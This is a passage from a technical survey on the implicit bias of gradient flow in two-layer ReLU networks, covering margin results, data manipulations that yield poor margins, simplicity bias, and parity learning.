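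With two groups, the final classifier is almost linear, but ReLU leaves a gap. Suppose (1, 0) has label +1 and (−1, 1) has label −1. The formula of Min and colleagues gives a final output proportional to

2φ(x₁) − φ(x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. Wherever this output isn't zero, its sign agrees with a linear classifier whose boundary is the line x₂ = 3x₁. In a 45-degree wedge that includes the point (−1, −2), both neurons are inactive and the network makes no prediction.

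The line x₂ = 3x₁ also differs from the boundary of w*, which is the vertical axis. The network achieves the largest normalized margin by using neurons of different strengths for the two classes, which an equal pair along w* can't do. Without symmetry, even an almost linear network with the largest normalized margin need not follow w*.

When the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, training leads to a linear boundary under still weaker conditions on the network. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that if only the incoming weights are trained, every KKT direction then has a linear boundary, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The vector perpendicular to this boundary is a weighted sum of the examples y_i x_i, with coefficients of similar size.

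The condition on the data is strict. For inputs of length 1 and α = 1/2, the largest inner product between two of the n examples must be at most 1/(24n). With 100 examples, this limit is 1/2400, and inputs with random directions would need almost six million dimensions for even a typical pair to meet it. A linear classifier can separate such data under any labelling, so a network can fit wrong labels and remain linear. Frei and colleagues used this to show that a network can memorize noise without losing accuracy on new data.

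### Equivalence to linear networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, traced several of these results to a common cause. Both ReLU and Leaky ReLU are the sum of a linear function and an absolute value:

φ(z) = ((1 + α)/2) z + ((1 − α)/2) |z|.

A two-layer network without bias terms is therefore the sum of a linear function and an even function (one that gives x and −x the same value). The only odd functions it can compute (those that change sign when their input does) are linear, however many neurons it has.

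On symmetric data, the target is odd. Zhang and colleagues proved that the network then learns like a two-layer linear network (one with no activation function), with either squared error or logistic loss. A ReLU network follows the same path at exactly half the speed, because the linear part of ReLU has slope 1/2. Linear networks with logistic loss were already known to converge to w*, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the positive result of Lyu and colleagues follows from this equivalence.

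The network is exactly equivalent to a linear network only while its positive and negative neurons balance. If the two groups are unequal, the output has a kink that no linear network can reproduce. Random starting weights rarely balance exactly, so a proof for random weights must also show that the imbalance disappears.

*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) studies a related regression problem. Gradient descent on squared error trains both layers of a network with two ReLU neurons to learn a linear target a·x from normally distributed inputs. The neurons' outgoing weights start with opposite signs. If the starting weights are moderately small and the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension, gradient descent recovers the target exactly with high probability.

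The loss has infinitely many flat regions where training can stall, which makes the problem harder than it looks. In some of these regions, both neurons point along a, with strengths c + 1 and −c for some positive c. Together they output ReLU(a·x), which is right for half of the inputs and zero for the rest. Tinaz and colleagues proved that training from small starting weights avoids these regions, because the neurons line up in opposite directions before they grow.

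In their experiments with random signs, the two-neuron network got stuck only when both outgoing weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. That matches the failure probability that Lyu and colleagues' theorem gives for m = 2. With four neurons, training usually succeeded, although the individual neurons didn't line up with a. Instead, the weights of the positive neurons added up to a, and those of the negative neurons added up to −a.

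| Source | Data | Network and starting weights | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Separable and symmetric | Leaky ReLU, small random weights | Linear function along w* |
| Sarussi and colleagues | Separable | Leaky ReLU, fixed outgoing weights, neurons assumed to agree late in training | Linear classifier |
| Min and colleagues | Orthogonally separable | ReLU, small weights with both layers balanced | One neuron direction per class |
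| Frei and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal | Leaky ReLU, fixed outgoing weights, any start | Linear classifier |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Normally distributed inputs, linear target | Two ReLU neurons of opposite sign, moderately small weights | The target function itself |

### How restrictive are symmetry and the absence of bias terms?

Few natural datasets are symmetric. A symmetric set of photographs with centred pixel values would have to pair each photograph with its negative, which would carry the opposite label. Lyu and colleagues suggest creating such partners artificially when the labels are known to come from a linear classifier, but in that case one could simply train a linear classifier.

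If the true rule isn't linear, the added partners can make the task impossible. For example, suppose three points lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle centred at the origin, all with label +1. Two ReLU neurons can classify them correctly by computing |x₁|. Once the dataset also contains the three opposite points with label −1, no two-layer network without bias terms can fit it. If one did, the averaging argument would turn it into a linear function that is positive at all three original points. But those points add up to zero, so the function's values at them must also add up to zero and can't all be positive. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem.

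Approximate symmetry may be enough for early alignment, which depends on averages over the whole dataset that a few unpaired examples barely change. Tinaz and colleagues require symmetry only in the distribution of the inputs, since a finite random sample almost never contains exact partners. The final margin is much more sensitive because it depends on the few examples closest to the boundary, and three added points are enough to spoil it.

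A network without bias terms can't separate a small circle of points from a larger one around the same centre, because multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its predicted class. Appending a 1 to an input can stand in for first-layer biases, but the input's partner must then end in −1. An ordinary bias term is the same for every input, so flipping only the original coordinates doesn't make the dataset symmetric.

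Bias terms don't necessarily make training less linear, though. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which ReLU networks with bias terms learned much like linear models, and concludes that the terms simplify the learning dynamics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bias terms are important for learning nonlinear tasks. Both can be true, since a network may learn like a linear model for much of training and still be able to represent functions that a linear model can't.

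Depth weakens the argument even without bias terms. Zhang and colleagues showed that deeper networks can compute nonlinear odd functions, so averaging f(x) and −f(−x) no longer guarantees a linear result. When they trained deep ReLU networks on linear targets, the weights formed simple structures similar to those in deep linear networks. This evidence is empirical, and the proof that a linear function has the largest margin applies only to two-layer networks.

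## How do three added data points leave gradient flow with a poor margin?

As a negative counterpart to the theorem on symmetric data, Lyu and colleagues proved that one can add three examples to a linearly separable dataset so that gradient flow from small initialization still ends at a linear boundary, even though a network with a bent boundary would have a larger normalized margin. In their abstract, they call guarantees of the largest margin "fragile" and the change "a simple data manipulation". Whether three points are a small change depends on how large they are compared with the rest of the data.

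### The hinted dataset

Let w* be the max-margin linear separator of the original data, and let w⊥ be any vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The added points, all labelled +1, are

Hw*, εw* + Kw⊥ and εw* − Kw⊥,

where H is large and ε is small. The point Hw* lies far from the boundary of w*, so call it the far point. The other two lie at distance ε from that boundary, on the positive side, and K steps to either side of w*. Call them the near points. Lyu and colleagues call the enlarged set a hinted dataset, since the new points are hints about the direction w*.

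All the labels still agree with w*, which also remains the linear separator with the largest margin. For any other w of length 1, the average of w·x over the two near points is ε(w·w*), because their sideways parts cancel. This average is less than ε, so at least one of the two points is closer than ε to that separator's boundary.

The theorem concerns a two-layer Leaky ReLU network with m neurons and balanced initialization. Each neuron k starts with a vector of small random incoming weights, w_k, and an outgoing weight, a_k, with magnitude ‖w_k‖ and a random sign. Gradient flow preserves this balance because a_k² and ‖w_k‖² change at the same rate. An outgoing weight could therefore change sign only if all the neuron's weights reached zero, which does not happen in finite time. Each neuron thus stays positive or negative throughout training, according to the initial sign of its outgoing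 weight.

For suitable H, K and ε and a sufficiently small starting scale, Lyu and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), the network's output divided by ‖θ‖² converges to

½ φ(w*·x).

This is the output of a single neuron with incoming weights w*/√2 and outgoing weight 1/√2, which together have squared norm 1. Its boundary is the hyperplane of w*.

The probability is the chance that at least one of the m neurons is positive, which is 50% for one neuron and 99.9% for ten. The symmetric theorem needed at least one neuron of each sign, so its probability was a little lower.

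### How the far point aligns the neurons

While the network's outputs are negligible, each example affects a neuron's direction in proportion to the example's length. A large enough H therefore makes the far point dominate G, the function that governs early alignment. Positive neurons then turn toward w* and negative neurons toward −w*, though the original data may shift these directions very slightly.

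The far point also makes the positive neurons grow faster than the negative ones. A positive neuron along w* responds to it with slope 1, but a negative neuron along −w* receives a negative input from it and responds with slope α. If the far point were the only example, the negative neurons would grow at α times the positive neurons' rate.

Both groups grow exponentially, so this difference compounds. Suppose all neurons start at size σ and the negative group's growth rate is a fraction ρ of the positive group's. When the positive neurons reach size r, the ratio of negative to positive neuron size is (σ/r)^(1−ρ), which goes to zero as σ does. The proof uses this to compare the whole network with a single positive neuron. On symmetric data ρ = 1, so both groups grow at the same rate.

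### How the near points keep the margin small

If ε is small enough, the near points have the smallest outputs under the one-neuron limit, so almost all of the remaining loss late in training comes from them. Outputs on negative examples are scaled down by α, so if the original data had margin γ, any ε less than αγ is small enough.

On symmetric data, the loss on the negative examples lets weaker negative neurons catch up with the positive ones. The near points remove this correction because both have label +1. The negative neurons respond to them with slope α, so they fall further behind. If α = 1/2, for example, they grow only by a factor of √2 each time the positive neurons double in size.

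The near points also give nonlinear networks an advantage. The two points lie on opposite sides of w*, so a straight boundary through the origin has to pass close to both, but a boundary that bends away from them on both sides can keep a much larger distance.

No network with a straight boundary can have that advantage, whatever its mix of neurons. The slope of φ is at most 1, so moving an input by distance 1 changes neuron k's contribution by at most |a_k|‖w_k‖, which is at most ½(a_k² + ‖w_k‖²). Summing over the neurons, the network's output changes by at most ½‖θ‖² per unit of distance. The output is zero on the boundary, so the normalized margin is at most half the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. On hinted data, a network with a straight boundary therefore has a normalized margin of at most ε/2, and the function ½φ(w*·x) reaches this value.

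The margin is therefore poor once the neurons line up along w* and −w* and stay there, because two such groups always produce a flat boundary. The unequal growth determines which function with that boundary the network approaches. In the unlikely case that all neurons are negative, they can still line up along −w*, where the output is −½φ(−w*·x), with the same boundary and a normalized margin of αε/2.

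### A numerical example

Let α = 1/2, and let the original dataset be (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, so that w* = (1, 0). This dataset is symmetric, and gradient flow would reach the largest margin on it without the added points. Choose H = 40, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, so that the added points are (40, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The proof requires H > 37.8 for these values.

A positive neuron along w* grows at the rate G(w*), which is half the average of y·φ(w*·x) over the five examples:

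(1 + 0.5 + 40 + 0.1 + 0.1)/10 = 4.17.

For a negative neuron along −w*, the slopes 1 and 1/2 change places:

(0.5 + 1 + 20 + 0.05 + 0.05)/10 = 2.16.

The appendix of Lyu and colleagues drops a factor of one half and would give 8.34 and 4.32, but the ratio is the same.

At these rates, a positive neuron grows from size 0.0001 to size 1 in 2.2 units of time, while a negative one grows from 0.0001 to 0.012. The rates fall before then, because the output on (40, 0) becomes large and the loss there almost vanishes. When we follow the logistic loss throughout, the negative neuron reaches about 0.02. Even at this size, the negative neurons are negligible, supplying about 0.02% of the output on positive examples.

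The nonlinear network has two positive neurons of equal size, with incoming weights along (0.507, 0.862) and (0.507, −0.862). The table compares it with the limit of gradient flow, after scaling both networks to a squared norm of 1.

| Example | Label | Correct-side output, one neuron along w* | Correct-side output, two tilted neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0.5 | 0.253 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.25 | 0.127 |
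| (40, 0) | +1 | 20 | 10.1 |
| (0.1, 1) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.127 |
| (0.1, −1) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.127 |

The smallest entry in each column is the normalized margin, so the tilted pair reaches about 0.127, compared with 0.05. For example, at the point (0.1, 1), one neuron in the tilted pair receives 0.0507 + 0.862 = 0.913 and returns it unchanged, while the other receives 0.0507 − 0.862 = −0.811 and returns −0.406. Each neuron's weights multiply its activation by 1/4, so the output is (0.913 − 0.406)/4 = 0.127.

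The pair's boundary is a wedge around the negative point, given by x₁ = −0.57|x₂|. It is 0.58 from the near points, compared with 0.1 for the vertical axis, but it is slightly closer to the negative point, at 0.87 instead of 1.

A smaller ε widens the gap and requires a larger H. At ε = 0.01, the straight boundary allows a normalized margin of at most 0.005, while a suitably tilted pair still reaches 0.113, more than 20 times as much.

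Lyu and colleagues assume that inputs have length at most 1. The example violates this, but dividing every point by 40 fixes it. The original examples are then at (0.025, 0) and (−0.025, 0), and the far point is at (1, 0). Both margins also shrink by a factor of 40, to 0.00125 and 0.0032. Gradient flow follows the same path as before, but with larger weights and at one fortieth of the speed.

### Why longer training doesn't find the bent boundary

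Gradient flow never moves from a margin of 0.05 to 0.127 because it keeps raising a smoothed version of the normalized margin, and the margin dips slightly between the two solutions. Suppose half of the positive neurons tilt upward from w* and half tilt downward. Up to an angle of 5.7 degrees, all of them remain active on both near points, so tilting only reduces their combined output, and the margin falls from 0.05 to 0.04975. Beyond that angle, each neuron is inactive on one of the near points and subtracts only half as much from the output there as it would with slope 1, so the margin begins to rise.

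When a neuron is within 5.7 degrees of w*, the near points together pull it along (0.1, 1) + (0.1, −1) = (0.2, 0), which is the direction of w*, and so keep it within that range. Early alignment brings every positive neuron well inside this range before the network fits anything, and none of them leaves.

A tiny positive neuron pointing straight up, outside the range, would behave differently. Once only the near points matter, it would grow in proportion to φ(1) + φ(−1) = 0.5, compared with 0.2 for neurons along w*. It would grow 2.5 times as fast and eventually pull the network toward a bent boundary. An idle neuron can therefore improve the one-neuron limit, as it can the poor direction that Vardi and colleagues constructed, if its outgoing weight can be positive. With balanced initialization, the idle neurons here all have negative outgoing weights, which stay negative.

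This also explains why the theorem is compatible with earlier positive results for very wide networks. Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that infinitely wide two-layer networks are biased toward the largest margin, as Vardi and colleagues summarize. Such a network can keep some neurons in every direction, including straight up. Lyu and colleagues instead fix the number of neurons, then make the starting weights small enough for all of them to line up. When the starting weights are chosen this way, adding neurons only raises the probability of the poor outcome.

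The escape would take an extremely long time in practice. If the stray neuron had size 0.0001 when the others reached size 1, it would catch up only when the others reached about size 460. The outputs on the near points would then be above 20,000 and the loss around e^(−20,000), far below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. A finite run could therefore stay at the straight boundary even when the limiting theory for wide networks predicts a better margin.

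Vardi and colleagues' example depended on an unlikely initialization, but on hinted data nearly every random initialization leads to the poor margin once the network has more than a few neurons.

### A poor margin is not necessarily a poor classifier

The theorem is about the margin on the training set and does not prove any loss of accuracy on new data. If the true labels follow w*, the straight boundary is perfect. The tilted pair in the numerical example would then misclassify the regions between the vertical axis and its wedge, which contain about 16% of inputs if inputs are spread evenly over all directions. If the true boundary were the wedge, the network from gradient flow would misclassify those inputs instead. The five examples do not determine which boundary is the true one.

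The straight boundary has the smaller margin, so margin-based generalization bounds would be weaker for it, but that doesn't necessarily mean it would generalize worse.

A larger normalized margin doesn't guarantee robustness to small changes in the input. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved that on certain datasets, small perturbations can change the predictions of every network that meets the KKT conditions, including the one with the largest normalized margin, even though robust networks exist. In a linear classifier, margin and robustness are the same thing, but in a network the normalized margin also depends on how large the weights must be to produce the output. The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions. In experiments with far more examples, the same small perturbation still changed the predictions on almost all of them.

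*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (2024), a later paper on a different architecture, did connect added data to worse performance on new inputs. It studies models that process a sequence by repeatedly updating a hidden state with a linear rule. By its theorem, gradient flow on one training set converges to a solution that generalizes, but adding certain correctly labeled examples to that set makes generalization worse.

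In both that result and the hinted dataset, correctly labelled examples change where training ends, but the harm differs. In the state space model, training no longer ends at a solution that works on new data, while on hinted data it stays with w* and misses only the larger margin. The proof also covers only the case where the model's input and output weights are fixed and the state update weights are trained, so it doesn't directly apply to two-layer classifiers.

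### How small is the manipulation?

The number of added points stays at three as the dataset grows, but their size grows with it. The neurons must end up close enough to w* to be active on both near points, which requires the tangent of their angle to w* to be below ε/K. The far point therefore has to determine the direction of the combined pull almost on its own. With ε/K = 0.1, the sideways pull of all the other data has to be less than a tenth of the pull along w*.

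As a rough example, consider a dataset of 1,000 examples of length 1 whose label-weighted average has length 0.5 and lies 30 degrees from w*. Together they pull about 430 units along w* and 250 units sideways, if we ignore the different slopes of the activation. The far point would need a length of about 2,000 to bring the total within the required angle, which would be obvious in a plot of the input lengths.

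In the numerical example, H can be much smaller than the proof requires. The original data lie exactly along w*, so they don't pull neurons sideways, and only the near points can attract neurons to other directions. Calculating G directly shows that w* is the only direction toward which positive neurons turn once H exceeds about 3.4. The proof requires 37.8 because its bounds hold for any separable dataset.

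An attacker could avoid the outlier by adding many ordinary examples instead. While the network's outputs are negligible, 40 copies of (1, 0) exert the same total pull as a single example at (40, 0). But if the original data pull strongly in another direction, adding only a few small points generally can't overcome them.

Common preprocessing could also undo this result. Rescaling each of the five inputs separately to length 1 would turn the far point into a second copy of (1, 0). Positive neurons would then turn toward two directions, one about 11 degrees above w* and the other about 11 degrees below, and the early network's boundary would no longer have to be straight. Dividing the whole dataset by one number, as in the conversion to the paper's convention, doesn't cause this because the far point stays 40 times as long as the original examples.

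Lyu and colleagues accurately call the manipulation simple in their abstract, since it follows one recipe for every separable dataset. But the theorem doesn't show that a slight disturbance of the data is enough to produce a poor margin, as the word "fragile" could suggest.

### Data that need no added points

The added points matter only because they create two conditions, which other data can meet naturally. Lyu and colleagues derive the result on hinted data from a more general theorem in their appendix, which requires both conditions. First, there must be a principal direction with which the examples (with the signs of the negative ones reversed) have large inner products on average. The far point provides this direction. Second, nearly all the support vectors of w*, the examples nearest to its boundary, must have the same label. The near points meet this second condition.

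Lyu and colleagues' example, with two rows of positive points on the right and one row of negative points on the left, meets these conditions without any added points. The innermost points of the positive rows act as the near points, and the rest of the data provides the pull toward w*.

Such data can look ordinary, as a small example shows. Ten positive points lie at heights 1 and −1, with first coordinates 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at each height, and four negative points lie at (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (−3, 0) and (−4, 0). No point is more than 4.2 from the origin. The function G again has a single best direction for positive neurons, w* = (1, 0), and one for negative neurons, −w*. The normalized margin with the straight boundary is again at most 0.05, while the same tilted pair as before reaches 0.127.

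Positive neurons grow only about 25% faster than negative ones here, because the negative points are nearly as influential as the positive ones. If both kinds of neuron start at 0.0001 and we ignore the later decline in the growth rates, the negative neurons would be about 16% of the positive neurons' size when the positive neurons reach 1. The network therefore approaches the one-neuron limit far more slowly than with a dominant far point, but its boundary is also straight in the meantime.

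Unequal class sizes can also let one class determine the average. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) analyses gradient flow on separable data with an angle Δ between the positive and negative inputs. If there are p positive examples for each negative one and p cos Δ is greater than 1, the label-weighted average has a positive inner product with both kinds of input. With five positive examples per negative one and an angle of 10 degrees, p cos Δ is 4.9. A classifier along the average would then misclassify every negative example, so training has to correct the direction later. The paper divides training into four phases.

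Gradient descent can also end with a poor margin when nobody has added points to mislead it. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trains two-layer ReLU networks on classes made up of Gaussian clusters, which are clouds of normally distributed points. Networks trained with gradient descent learn a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin. Networks trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, learn a nonlinear boundary that is closer to the best possible one and classify new data more accurately. This is stronger evidence of practical harm than the hinted dataset provides, though it comes from one family of artificial data.

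### Data on which the margin cannot be much worse

Poor margins of this kind are much harder to produce when the data are nearly orthogonal. For such data, *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei and colleagues, 2022) proves that every KKT direction has a linear boundary. The vector perpendicular to this boundary need not be w*, but it approximately maximizes the margin.

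*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a related result for gradient descent with finite steps. On nearly orthogonal data, all training examples end up with the same normalized margin. On hinted data, by contrast, a small group of examples is left close to the boundary while the others are far away. In the numerical example, the output on the far point is 400 times the output on the near points.

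A hinted dataset like the one in the example can't be nearly orthogonal. Its two near points have the same label but point in almost opposite directions, 169 degrees apart, and the far point is parallel to the original examples. The poor margin depends on these departures from orthogonality, so the theorem applies to every separable dataset only because the added points can introduce them.

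## What does gradient flow do when no linear classifier fits the data?

On hinted data, gradient flow fits every training example, though with a poor margin. When no linear classifier fits the data, training may not fit every example. The network may learn a suitable nonlinear function after a delay, or it may stop permanently at a simple function that gets some of the training labels wrong. If the labels are noisy, this simple function can predict new data better than one that interpolates (matches every training label exactly, including the noisy ones).

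### A few directions at any width

Early alignment doesn't require linearly separable data, because the function G that governs it is defined for every dataset. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) analyzed a two-layer network with a slightly smoothed ReLU activation, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss, from small initialization until its weights reached ordinary size. They proved that, at any width, the neurons that matter cluster around the directions in which G is largest in absolute value.

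Earlier work described how neurons turn toward any local maximum or minimum of G. Tsoy and Konstantinov also compared how fast the neurons grow. An aligned neuron grows at a rate equal to the size of G in its direction, so neurons at a lower peak fall behind exponentially, as the negative neurons do on hinted data. As the starting weights approach zero, neurons at lower peaks become negligible compared with those at the highest peaks.

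After alignment, the leading neurons grow while barely changing direction, and the network behaves like a smaller one with a single neuron for each direction. Adding neurons makes it more likely that every direction attracts at least one, but it doesn't add directions. The resulting function is simple in that a few neurons could compute it, but it can still be nonlinear.

### XOR-like data

XOR ("exclusive or") is the standard example of a task that no linear classifier can solve. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's version, the positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1). The inputs may have further coordinates, but these are small. For the four cluster centres alone, with ReLU,

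G(w) = (|w₁| − |w₂|)/8.

The label-weighted average μ is zero, so there is no linear direction for the neurons to follow. Instead, G is largest at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and smallest at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Positive neurons therefore turn toward the positive clusters and negative neurons toward the negative ones. If all four groups are equally strong, the network computes a multiple of

φ(x₁) + φ(−x₁) − φ(x₂) − φ(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|,

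and its decision boundary consists of the two diagonals. The network is nonlinear as soon as its neurons have aligned, without a linear phase beforehand.

A random neuron has roughly a one-in-four chance of starting with the right sign and on the right side for a given cluster. If the clusters are tight, the probability that all four directions each attract a neuron is therefore at least about 79% with ten neurons and 98.7% with twenty.

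In an experiment with 4,096 neurons, almost all ended up along the four predicted directions, and the few others had smaller weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov also moved the clusters so that the positive and negative axes met at 60 degrees instead of 90. Positive neurons then settled at right angles to the negative clusters, and negative neurons at right angles to the positive ones, instead of pointing at the clusters. G has its extremes in these directions, and neurons along them respond to only one class.

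### Why the bias can grow stronger late in training

When the weights reach ordinary size, those that don't point along the two axes are small but still present. With logistic loss, the weights then grow without limit. On the four cluster centres, equal outputs mean equal losses, so the pull on each neuron still has the shape of G. Weights along the two axes therefore grow fastest, and the share of all other weights goes to zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this extreme simplicity bias.

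Their proof for the end of training assumes that in a network with only four neurons, one per cluster, the neurons stay on the axes and end up equally strong. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that this endpoint is a strict local maximum of the normalized margin, and that the four-neuron network reaches perfect accuracy if the clusters are very tight. In a simulation, the neurons' strengths started up to a thousandfold apart and became almost equal. This is good evidence for the assumption, but not a proof.

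On the four centres alone, the endpoint has the largest normalized margin that any two-layer ReLU network can reach. Neuron k adds at most |a_k|‖w_k‖ to the sum of the four margins (label times output), so the sum is at most ‖θ‖²/2 and the smallest margin is at most ‖θ‖²/8. The network |x₁| − |x₂| attains this bound. Early alignment therefore leads to the largest margin on this data, but it prevents the network from reaching the largest margin on hinted data.

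Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for the same late effect in an 18-layer residual network. Each training image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and the digit always matched the photograph's class, so the digit alone was enough for perfect training accuracy. At various points in training, they trained a linear classifier on the values in the network's last layer to recognize the photographs when the digits were random.

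This classifier never exceeded about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained only on the photographs. With mild regularization, its accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without regularization, its accuracy didn't fall, but its weights had to be about 50 times as large. The information about the photographs apparently remained but had become very small relative to the rest, as the theory for two-layer networks would suggest.

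### A network that cannot fit three points

On XOR-like data, the early directions are enough to fit every example, but this is not true of every dataset. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a three-point regression dataset on which a ReLU network trained with squared error stops at a positive loss, no matter how many neurons it has.

The following numbers meet their conditions. The inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1, so the points form a V. Each input also has a second entry equal to 1, which acts as a bias term. No straight line passes through all three points, but two positive neurons can fit them almost exactly:

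φ(1.056x + 0.05) + φ(−1.056x + 0.05).

Training from small initialization doesn't find this solution. While the outputs are near zero, each example on which a positive neuron is active pulls it in the direction of the input times the target. A positive neuron that is active only on the right-hand point turns toward (0.9, 1), which makes it active on the other two points as well. The combined pull of all three then turns it toward (0, 1), where its output is the same for every x. The same happens to every positive neuron that starts active on at least one point. Positive neurons that are inactive on all three points never change, and negative neurons shrink because all the targets are positive.

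The aligned neurons then grow together until the network outputs 0.7 at all three points. This is the least squares solution, the linear function with the smallest squared error on the training data. Its output is too low by 0.3 at each outer point and too high by 0.6 in the middle. These errors cancel for a neuron that is active everywhere, so the neuron stops changing.

A positive neuron pointing along (1, 0) could still reduce the loss, since it would raise the output at the right-hand point without affecting the other two. But early alignment has left no active neuron pointing that way. A negative neuron can't help. Because ReLU is convex, the neuron's activation at the middle point is at most the average of its activations at the outer points. It would therefore lower the outer outputs, which are already too low, by at least as much on average as it lowers the middle one.

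Boursier and Flammarion call this endpoint a spurious stationary point. It is a local minimum or a saddle point, depending on the starting weights. At a saddle point, some tiny change to the weights would lower the loss, but gradient flow doesn't make that change. The result holds even for infinitely wide networks, as does their theorem on early alignment. It doesn't contradict earlier proofs that such networks reach the lowest possible loss, because those proofs require a differentiable activation or infinitely many examples, and under either condition neurons continue to point in every direction.

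In an experiment with three similar points that were slightly outside the theorem's conditions, the network had settled on the least squares line after 2 million steps. On a larger dataset, another network became equivalent to one with five neurons, although fitting the data exactly requires eight.

The failure depends on the starting weights and the activation function. In the theorem, each outgoing weight starts at least as large in magnitude as the length of its neuron's incoming weight vector, so its sign stays fixed during training. If some outgoing weights start smaller, they can change sign, and the network fits the three points. Leaky ReLU also removes the failure in this example, unless the starting weights are allowed to be smaller for wider networks. Boursier and Flammarion expect that training can fail in the same way on a classification task, but this is an open question.

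### When more data prevent interpolation

If the middle target of 0.1 is correct, the network has missed a real pattern. If it is a measurement error, a flat line may be the better answer. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a setting in which stopping early in this sense is clearly beneficial. A linear "teacher" produces the targets, and random noise is added to each:

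y = β·x + noise.

With more examples than input dimensions, no linear function fits all the noisy targets. A wide ReLU network generally can, but only by learning the noise. The theorem says that if the number of examples n is at least of order d³ log d, gradient flow from small initialization doesn't interpolate, whatever the width. With high probability, it converges to

φ(β₊·x) − φ(−β₋·x).

Here β₊ is the least squares solution for the examples with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the one for the rest. The two solutions are almost equal when n is large. If they were exactly equal, the expression would reduce to a linear function. The network therefore ends close to the least squares solution for all the data.

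Early alignment explains why more data make the network simpler. With few examples, G can have many peaks and troughs, some caused only by noise in individual targets. If the n examples are orthogonal, there are on the order of 2ⁿ candidate directions. Neurons spread over many of these directions can later fit the noise. As n grows, the noise averages out, and the pull on neurons approaches its expected value with an error of order √(d log n / n). If the teacher is linear and the input distribution is symmetric, only two opposite directions then remain.

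From that point, the network acts like two neurons. With d = 5, the final function has only ten adjustable numbers, the entries of β₊ and β₋, which are too few to fit thousands of noisy targets.

### Why this helps on new data

The least squares solution averages the noise over all the examples, so its extra squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks in proportion to d/n. Suppose d = 5, n = 5,000 and the noise has variance 0.09. If each half of the data determines one of the two solutions, the extra error is about 0.09 × 5/2,500, or 0.00018. A network that interpolates fits the noise in every target, and its extra error generally doesn't go to zero as n grows with d fixed.

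Boursier and Flammarion tested this with a network of 10,000 neurons in five dimensions, which has 60,000 weights. With 500 examples, the network interpolated, and its test error was much higher than that of least squares. This changed at around 3,000 examples, and with 5,000 the network no longer interpolated and its test error was close to the noise level. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons pointed within about 26 degrees of the least squares direction or its opposite, compared with 31% with 500.

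The theorem requires some artificial conditions, including that no inputs lie close to the plane where β·x = 0. The experiment used normally distributed inputs, which violate this condition, and a few neurons failed to align. These neurons later fitted some of the noise but barely changed the test error. Networks with a smooth activation (GELU) trained with the Adam optimizer behaved similarly.

The required number of examples rises steeply with the dimension d. In ten dimensions, the network stopped interpolating the data at around 10,000 examples and only came close to least squares at around 80,000. Boursier and Flammarion consider the 10,000 figure roughly consistent with growth proportional to d³, but two values of d are too few to establish a rate.

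The benefit also depends on the true rule. Here it is linear, so a linear solution is nearly ideal. If it were the V in the three-point example, the same mechanism would remove signal instead of noise.

### Targets with no linear part

Starting with a linear classifier does not help when the target is a parity. In the ±1 form of a parity, the inputs are d random signs, and the label is the product of k of them. If k is at least 2, each coordinate is +1 equally often in both classes, so no linear classifier does better than guessing on new data.

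The XOR clusters have no linear part either, but there the gradient is strong from the start because the irrelevant coordinates are small. In a parity, the irrelevant coordinates are as large as the relevant ones, and the first gradient barely distinguishes between them. Suppose y = x₁x₂x₃x₄. The average push on a neuron's weight for x₁ is proportional to the average of

y x₁ φ′(w·x) = x₂x₃x₄ φ′(w·x),

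since x₁² = 1. If the slope φ′ were constant, this average would be zero. It differs from zero only to the extent that the slope depends on the product x₂x₃x₄, and with a smooth activation this dependence is roughly proportional to w₂w₃w₄. Random weights have a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100, so the signal is about 0.001. For an irrelevant coordinate, the corresponding product contains five weights, and the signal is only about 0.00001.

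A single example contributes noise of size about 1. Averaging over T examples reduces the noise to about 1/√T, so detecting a signal of 0.001 takes about a million examples, which is d³ for d = 100. In general, a parity of k coordinates has a signal of about d^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about d^(k−1) examples.

### Leap complexity

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended this calculation to sums of such products. Once a network has learned one term, its weights on the coordinates in that term are large, so other terms that share those coordinates become easier to find. The difficulty therefore depends on how many new coordinates the network has to find at once.

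The leap complexity measures this number. To compute it, we arrange the terms of the target in some order and count the coordinates in each term that don't appear in earlier terms. The largest count is the leap for that order, and the leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orders. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for a target with leap complexity L, SGD with a fresh example at every step needs about d steps when L is 1 or 2, and about d^(L−1) steps when L is larger. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

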